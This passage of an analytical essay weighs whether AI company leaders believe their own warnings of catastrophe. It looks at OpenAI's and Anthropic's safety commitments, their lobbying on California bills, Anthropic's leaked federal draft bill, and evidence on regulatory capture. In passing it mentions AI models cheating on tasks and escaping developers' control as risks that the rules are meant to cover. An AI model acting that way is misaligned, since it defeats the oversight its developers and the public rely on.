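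The broken promise is some of the best evidence against the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders at that time. Competition partly excuses them, because computing power spent on alignment could not be used to improve products. But they had described alignment as an unsolved problem on which human survival might depend, and they had chosen how much computing power to promise. People who believed that might still break the promise under pressure, but people who had made it for publicity would be more likely to. Moral licensing also predicts a generous public promise followed by little effort to keep it.

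OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter rule. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also lets the company weaken its commitments, and in announcing it, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more careful than the rival.

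A sincere leader might want such a clause, because withholding a model that helps people build weapons prevents less harm once a rival has released a similar one. But the clause also lets the least careful company lower everyone's standards, even if each of the others can say it is still a little safer.

Astra was the first real test of the rule to halt. OpenAI paused many uses of the model but continued others under stricter controls. On 7 August it said that Astra might be at the Critical level. On 1 September it confirmed this and, in the same statement, declared the safeguards sufficient for release. By then it was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have followed the rule, but outsiders can't be sure because it decided for itself when the rule applied and what would satisfy it.

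### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that from the start a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

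Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that its third safety level, ASL-3, no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that level. The title of a forum post that day summed up critics' view: *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

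But Anthropic did keep the main commitment. It released Opus 4 with the new protections, including filters against requests for help with weapons, and in 2026 it promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. Building the protections took a great deal of work, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of the policy at Anthropic. That work is evidence of real concern about biological weapons, but weaker evidence of concern about losing control of AI, which the protections do little to prevent.

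In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets out strict safeguards for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
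- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

In April it added that it might also pause in other situations.

Anthropic's reason is that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had ever required a pause. A leader who sincerely feared less careful rivals might do this, but so might one who had never intended to stop. Either way, the promise turned out to be barely binding, because Anthropic could withdraw it before having to pause.

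Williams and Freund write that an actual pause "would have been a credible signal" and could have prompted others to act, though they had never thought one likely. They prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Anthropic could have avoided much of this criticism by keeping the promise and using the exception later, so its openness is slight evidence of good faith.

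Anthropic also changed its definition of when AI counts as having automated AI research in February, April and July 2026. Under the July definition, AI that makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be does not cross the threshold if the overall pace is steady or slowing. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is probably true, but a company that wanted to avoid its own rules would also change the definition as its models approached the threshold.

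### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with them. Giving evaluators such access could be better evidence than a delayed release that executives believe their own warnings. A delay loses the same sales whatever the executives believe, but an evaluator who can read internal messages is a much greater threat to executives who dismiss the danger in private than to those who discuss it seriously.

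The signal works only if evaluators can publish what they find. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise its conduct as long as they keep its secrets. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family or romantic relationship with anyone there. But under the February version of the policy, Anthropic had to arrange a review only if it had a very capable model and had removed significant parts of the report. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has also been able to request one.

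Evaluators with an employee's access could also check claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust. For example, they could find out whether the computers and data were ready when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. If both were ready, the delay was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. If not, Anthropic gave up little and got credit for a delay that would have happened anyway. But even an evaluator who found a serious danger could not order a halt.

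### What the companies spend on safety

Hardly any figures allow a fair comparison between spending on safety and spending on capability. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That is a substantial amount, but the percentage is relative to the monitored activity, not to all of the company's computing. If the monitored activity made up a tenth of the total, monitoring would add only 2% to it.

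In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superintelligence. Epoch AI has estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, 500 times as much. The comparison is poor because it leaves out what OpenAI spent on its own safety staff and their computing.

Better accounts would not fully solve the problem, because much of this work has two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions and stop cheating on tasks may help prevent a disaster, but it also makes the product more useful, so a company with no fear of AI would pay for some of it. Spending on research that customers will never notice, such as work on controlling systems that don't exist yet, would reveal more about a company's concern. The team that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power did that kind of work.

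### Independent scorecards

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published grades that a panel of outside experts had given to eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and Musk's xAI a D. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans.

The three highest grades went to companies whose leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Meta, whose chief executive had dismissed the danger, did badly. This is modest evidence that the warnings are sincere, because if they were only advertising, there would be no reason to expect the companies that warn most to take more precautions. But xAI also did badly, although Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry. Even the best companies got low marks for existential safety, which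 means they had done least about the danger that their leaders describe as the gravest.

The grades depend partly on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic wrote in its answers to the index's survey, published in Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), that it expected to share more about its whistleblowing policy "in the near future". The institute also campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. A Stanford index from the same month measures only transparency. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic did not make clear which of its products had supplied user data for training Claude 4. A company can be open about a reckless plan, so transparency scores are weak evidence of how frightened its leaders are.

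### Whether believers would act differently

The objection that leaders who believed their own warnings would stop building extends to how they run their companies. They sell shares and launch models with slogans. Karpf's remark about Anthropic going public is one example of this objection.

The usual reply is that a careful company can lower the total risk by joining the race. The share sale is consistent with this reasoning, since a careful company needs money to keep up. It is also consistent with ordinary ambition, and it may make caution harder later, because shareholders can object to delays.

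But the entry calculation does not justify everything a company does after it joins. It depends on the company being much more careful than its rivals, so a sincere founder should accept any precaution that reduces the risk and barely reduces the company's lead. Refusing such precautions is therefore better evidence that a founder is insincere than refusing to stop. Williams and Freund suggest two "relatively low-cost" steps that Anthropic could have promised in February: minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out, though the company may have wanted flexibility or thought its other safeguards were enough.

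Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, which makes the promise less informative. Hubinger's public doubts in September about Anthropic's progress on alignment had not changed Amodei's mind.

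## What the companies asked lawmakers for

Leaders who sincerely fear catastrophe and those who want to shut out competitors would both ask for regulation. The rules the companies wanted, and what they did when a bill was close to passing, are therefore better evidence of their motives than a general call for regulation.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want governments to regulate them, because a government can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major airline start since 1938. The existing airlines had a much stronger reason to organise and lobby than passengers did, because each airline gained a great deal from this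 while each passenger lost only a little on each ticket.

Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than the regulators. Lawmakers who realise how little they know ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups might also capture an AI regulator, such as lawyers, universities and the health-care industry, whose income AI threatens. They would presumably want rules that hold AI back.

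In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy called raising rivals' costs, in which a company backs a rule that burdens it because the rule burdens its competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs any AI company $20 million a year in audits and paperwork (the figures are invented). That is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, 4% for one that sells $500 million and 20% for one that sells $100 million. If the smallest company closes and the largest picks up half of that company's sales, at a profit of 60 cents on the dollar, the largest gains $30 million. After subtracting the $20 million, it is $10 million better off than it would be without the law.

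If the law exempts companies with sales below $500 million, the smallest company stays open, and the largest spends $20 million without driving it out of business. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs should therefore oppose exemptions for small firms.

People can support the same rule for moral or commercial reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, referring to laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegally while the shops were closed. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023, casting worried researchers as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. Yandle described two separate groups, but the head of an AI company could have both motives.

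Critics use "capture" for two strategies that lead to opposite kinds of lobbying. In exclusion, a company seeks strict rules that keep rivals out. In dilution, it calls for rules in public while weakening them in private. Critics have accused tobacco and oil companies of both, citing Philip Morris's support for cigarette regulation and Exxon's support for a carbon tax.

A company that wants to exclude competitors should support strict bills and oppose exemptions. A company that wants to dilute regulation should resist strict bills once they might pass, and favour a weak national law that overrides state laws (pre-emption). Someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe should support strict bills but accept exemptions for firms whose models are not dangerous.

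### OpenAI's licences and the European law

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Critics quickly suspected that he wanted to shut out competitors, since OpenAI had the leading model and could afford the lawyers. But Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, which does not fit that motive. The proposal carried little risk for OpenAI, because no licensing bill was close to passing.

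TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials an unpublished paper in September 2022, while the EU was preparing a binding AI law. The paper argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought heavy duties. The European Parliament's June 2023 text put lighter duties on such models, though Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for this. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

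This is weaker evidence of dilution than it first seems, because the high-risk category mainly concerned uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An executive could fear losing control of a superintelligence and still think those rules were a poor way to prevent it. Smaller companies also lobbied. In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the French government pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models, as Stigler's theory would predict for a firm that feared the cost.

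In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous", according to the Washington Post. That nearly reversed his proposal of two years earlier, which his warning had seemed to call for, even though AI had become more capable in the meantime. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. Altman may have changed his mind about regulation or about competition with China.

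### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 gave the companies a clearer choice in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

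OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. No comparable federal bill was close to passing. Google and Meta also opposed the California bill. If the biggest companies had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed a law with fixed costs. Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

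Competition between American companies does not explain OpenAI's opposition to the bill, because the bill applied to any of them that did business in California. That opposition, along with the broken promise about computing power, is therefore some of the best evidence from that period against the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders. It is not conclusive, because a sincere person could have thought the bill would drive developers elsewhere or require useless precautions.

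In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power under the bill to act before harm occurred and rely more on lawsuits afterwards. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Penalties after the fact are of little use against a disaster that nobody can undo, so Anthropic's request fits badly with its warnings. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argues that a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so he preferred transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter ones. This reasoning also favoured lighter rules while Anthropic was growing. But it implied that he would ask for stricter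 rules once the risks were clear, and he did so in 2026.

California passed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies", which must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

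Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published much of what the law required, so it had to change little, and its support is weak evidence that its leaders believe their warnings. OpenAI did not formally oppose the bill, but asked Newsom to count companies as complying if they had already accepted certain European or federal commitments.

That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that Senate Bill 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to shut out smaller competitors, but not to the charge that it preferred weak rules.

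### Money in elections

In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave his own money. The group wanted one light national standard instead of many state laws. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Meta set up its own political groups to support friendly candidates in the states.

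Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an opposing group.

Brockman's donation fits the dilution strategy better than anything Altman said. In November 2026 both men publicly warned that AI might escape human control, yet Brockman had helped fund a campaign against a politician who wrote a law about that danger. He may have become more worried after he gave the money, in which case his later donations should be different.

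Anthropic's $20 million gift is a costly signal only in a limited sense. It was about 0.001% of the company's valuation of nearly $2 trillion, and it also earned the company goodwill among people who worry about AI. The political risk was probably more significant than the expense, since officials who disliked Anthropic's views could award or withhold government contracts. But a company hoping to benefit from regulation would take the same risk if the candidates it helped would write the rules it wanted.

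Anthropic's opposition to pre-emption in 2025 is better evidence, because a company that wanted weak rules everywhere would have kept quiet. That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal safety law to replace them. The ban would have spared Anthropic from state regulation, but Amodei opposed it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

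### Amodei's framework of June 2026

By June 2026 Amodei was asking for much more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared advanced AI to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. He proposed that outside experts test each model for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

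Amodei's framework would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. He wrote that Congress should override state laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that even then pre-emption should be "surgical".

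The framework is poorly suited to shutting out smaller competitors, because a fine based on revenue costs the largest companies most and the exemption protects most start-ups. It is also stricter than a company trying to weaken regulation would want, provided the proposal was sincere. A published framework isn't binding, so the text that Anthropic gave lawmakers privately was a better test of sincerity. That text became public in October.

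### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft as 37 pages long and unfinished, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and alternative titles. The draft did not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, soon confirmed that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices.

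The draft made the Department of Commerce the regulator. Developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

The conditions for suspending a model were narrow. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

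The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on subjects such as child safety, privacy and civil rights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

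Anthropic's private draft was weaker than its public framework in several ways:

| | Public framework, June 2026 | Private draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Have to meet standards; the government authorises and inspects any private ones | Certify themselves, with no standards or licences |
| **Blocking a model** | The government can block it, in light of an outside assessment | Commerce has to make its own case to a court, which defers to neither Commerce nor the evaluator |
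| **State laws** | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | The bill overrides them although it is weaker than the framework |
| **Later changes** | Rules can start light and adapt as AI improves | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Their earlier version already required independent safety audits and incident reports, and it overrode state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept overriding state laws, and that Trahan decided to support the bill because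 of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both required outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act set standards for them. Under Anthropic's draft, a laboratory that disliked a strict evaluator could hire a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

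Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". Under the bill, a court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin thought the bill would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law.

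Hashim also objected that only Congress could strengthen the rules later, although Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself by the following year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, said that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including security, containment failures and automated AI research.

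### Anthropic's reply

Cimino defended parts of the draft and promised to revise others. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length and disputes it point by point.

Cimino said Anthropic still wanted Congress to override state safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard. He admitted that the wording was not precise enough and said the company would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He noted that some members of Congress would not vote for a law that placed no limits on regulation. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not a very strong standard.

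Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse, as courts do when regulators act on urgent dangers in factories. Mowshowitz replied that people can weigh benefits and drawbacks when the danger is ordinary, but that some AI disasters would be permanent. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He pointed out that the government had already done roughly this with Claude Fable 5, but without a proper legal procedure.

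Cimino said that the figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The figures match those in California's Senate Bill 53, which uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft instead used them to decide when a court could stop a model, and added that the danger must be imminent. To get such an order after the break-in at Hugging Face, Commerce would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen.

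Amodei gave his own account on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legal language, and that his team had gone too far by writing a complete document with overly broad pre-emption. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would join the lobbying himself in the coming months.

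### What the draft suggests about Anthropic

The draft is the best evidence of dilution at Anthropic because it was weaker than what the company had asked for in public, and the company did not expect the public to see it. Negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, so it is strange that Anthropic asked for less than it had in public. Competition does not explain the choice either, because stricter evaluators and a blocking power that was easier to use would also have applied to its rivals.

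Fear of the government might explain part of the draft. The Trump administration had designated Anthropic a national security risk, and Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. A leader who sincerely feared AI might still refuse to give a hostile official the power to switch off the company's models. That would account for the court's role and the ban on other agencies acting, but not for evaluators who certify themselves, since better evaluators would make an arbitrary decision harder to defend.

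If Amodei never read the draft, it is better evidence of what his company does without his attention than of what he believes. A chief executive can't read everything, but he had called for binding law in June and a slower industry in September, and the draft was his company's attempt to turn the first idea into legislation.

The complaints from Sacks and from the safety advocates partly contradict each other. Sacks wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. But if Bullock is right that auditors would compete by being cheap and undemanding, compliance would cost small firms little, and the draft would be a poor way to shut them out.

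In late October, Newsquawk relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put another AI safety bill on hold. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had cited sources who called it the only bill with a chance before 2027. Delaying it could amount to resisting a workable rule, which would be strong evidence against a leader's sincerity. But Punchbowl's sources were unnamed, and Anthropic might have objected because the bill was too strict or because it was too weak. Objecting that it was too weak would instead be evidence of sincerity.

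On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei went further and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

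A large company can spread the $20 million fixed cost of an audit over more sales, but its size doesn't shorten a compulsory 90-day wait. The company whose models are improving fastest also loses the most progress during the wait. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf says, the rule would hurt it at least as much as any other company, so this proposal is the hardest to explain as an attempt to exclude competitors. Whether Anthropic keeps the wait in the text it gives to lawmakers will be better evidence of its motives than the essay is.

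### Whom the thresholds would burden

| Proposal | Models covered | Small firms | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences, 2023 | Above an unspecified level of capability | Spared below that level | Spared below that level |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | No exemption by revenue | Exempt from some duties, but not above 10²⁵ |
| Senate Bill 1047, 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Spared unless they could spend that much | Covered |
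| Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties start at $500 million in revenue | Covered |
| Amodei's framework, June 2026 | Above 10²⁵ operations | Exempt below $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending | No separate exemption |
| Anthropic's draft, September 2026 | Above 10²⁵ operations | A revenue test of $500 million | Later fine-tuning counts towards the total |

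Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its developer often earns little from it directly, so a revenue test can exempt a developer that a compute test would cover.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's objection that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, 100 times the threshold that Anthropic wants. A rough calculation supports him, since it suggests that a well-funded start-up could afford to train a model at the threshold. Running 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of full speed, and would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, a leading model would cost about $1.4 billion.

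But Sacks's argument applies to a threshold based on compute alone. Under Amodei's framework, a start-up that spent $14 million on training would be exempt unless it also passed one of the spending or revenue tests. Firms just above the line have the most reason to complain. In the invented example, a company with $500 million in sales spends 4% of that on compliance, 40 times the share the largest company spends. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this problem.

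Another difficulty is that the draft's definition of a frontier model counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. A start-up that made small changes to a large open-weight model might cross the compute threshold without having done much training itself. Even then, Rijo's summary suggests the heaviest duties would fall on the biggest laboratories.

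Rules can also burden open-weight developers without mentioning them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can obey an order to withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators would therefore have to be stricter with open-weight models before release. The safety concern is real, and stricter rules would also help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and competes with free ones.

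Sacks made a related accusation in July, arguing in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that treating Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual-property theft would hurt American firms that build on them, such as Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor. This is a stronger example of possible exclusion than the safety thresholds, because Anthropic would gain directly if its customers avoided those models. Sacks also has an interest, as he co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups.

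Product liability, which Sacks prefers to approval in advance, makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Constantin notes that the European Union chose a strict version for AI, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids the fixed cost of getting approval, which falls hardest on small firms. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

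### What experts say about the industry's influence

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put some goals ahead of others, rather than to strict rules that shut out small firms.

Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems lawmakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. Seven mentioned the prestige of people in the industry, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media.

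Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work but not how common it is, and the experts interviewed could not know executives' motives. Someone who sincerely wanted to warn the world would also try to set the agenda. An executive who persuades senators to think about extinction instead of copyright changes the agenda in the same way whether or not the executive is afraid.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the related argument that companies can use safety tests and alignment methods to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The self-certifying evaluators in Anthropic's draft fit this description well, though the laws Anthropic supported in California and New York were binding.

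### What lobbying records miss

American companies must file quarterly reports of what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI's total rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The reports list the subjects and often the bills that a company discussed, but not what it asked for, so a company that wanted a stricter bill and one that wanted to defeat it could file nearly identical reports.

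The totals also leave out much of what companies spend to influence policy. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, about 70 times what OpenAI reported for lobbying in 2024, and none of it counts as lobbying. Companies can also work through trade associations, pay for research or meet state officials, and state lobbying records are separate from the federal ones. An executive who warns a senator in private may never appear in the records.

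Leaks fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. The public can compare Anthropic's private draft with its public framework because someone gave the draft to a reporter. Google, Meta and OpenAI may have sent Congress texts that differ at least as much from their public statements. Judging Anthropic harshly for its draft while assuming the others wrote nothing similar would reward the companies whose documents have stayed secret.

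## How investors, customers and the public respond to the warnings

The hype explanation is that AI leaders warn of catastrophe to impress investors and customers. This can work only if the warnings make either group willing to pay more.

### How a warning could sell AI

The theory has three steps:

1. An executive says that AI could kill everyone, and listeners conclude that the company's AI is immensely powerful or soon will be.
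2. They reason that something so powerful must also be able to do a great deal of profitable work.
3. Investors then pay more for the company's shares, or customers pay more for its products.

Serazio jokes that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. People discount a company's boasts about its power, but they may find a warning more convincing because companies usually hide their products' flaws.

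In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the claims made for a product. His examples included critics of social media who believed the companies' claims about their power to steer users and called that power sinister. Such critics advertise the product without meaning to. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people concerned with AI's present harms have used the same word to dismiss warnings of extinction. Unlike the critics Vinsel described, however, the head of an AI company profits if the warning works as an advertisement.

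The second step is the weakest. A car with faulty brakes is dangerous without being powerful, and a bank has little use for an AI that might deceive its staff. Warnings also invite regulation. A simple formula shows the trade-off for an investor:

value of the company = *p* × *W* × *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the company's AI becomes as powerful as its makers hope, *W* is what the company would then be worth if nobody interfered, and *k* is the fraction of *W* left after new laws, lawsuits, delays and lost customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 20%, *W* is $5 trillion and *k* is 90%, so that the company is worth $900 billion. If a warning raises *p* to 24% but lowers *k* to 75%, the company is still worth $900 billion. A warning increases the company's value only if it raises *p* by a larger factor than it lowers *k*. It has little effect on *p* among investors who are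 already convinced. Someone who puts *p* at 90% can raise their valuation by at most a ninth, because *p* cannot exceed 100%.

The AI industry's television commercials present AI as helpful and familiar, which suggests that fear does not sell it to consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy of these commercials and found themes such as efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment". In some, people use AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If the warnings are advertisements, they are more likely aimed at investors than at consumers.

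### Whether warnings make AI seem more powerful

The closest experimental test of the first step is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, though it studied a different question. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

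People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them. The increase was 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points, but this could easily be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

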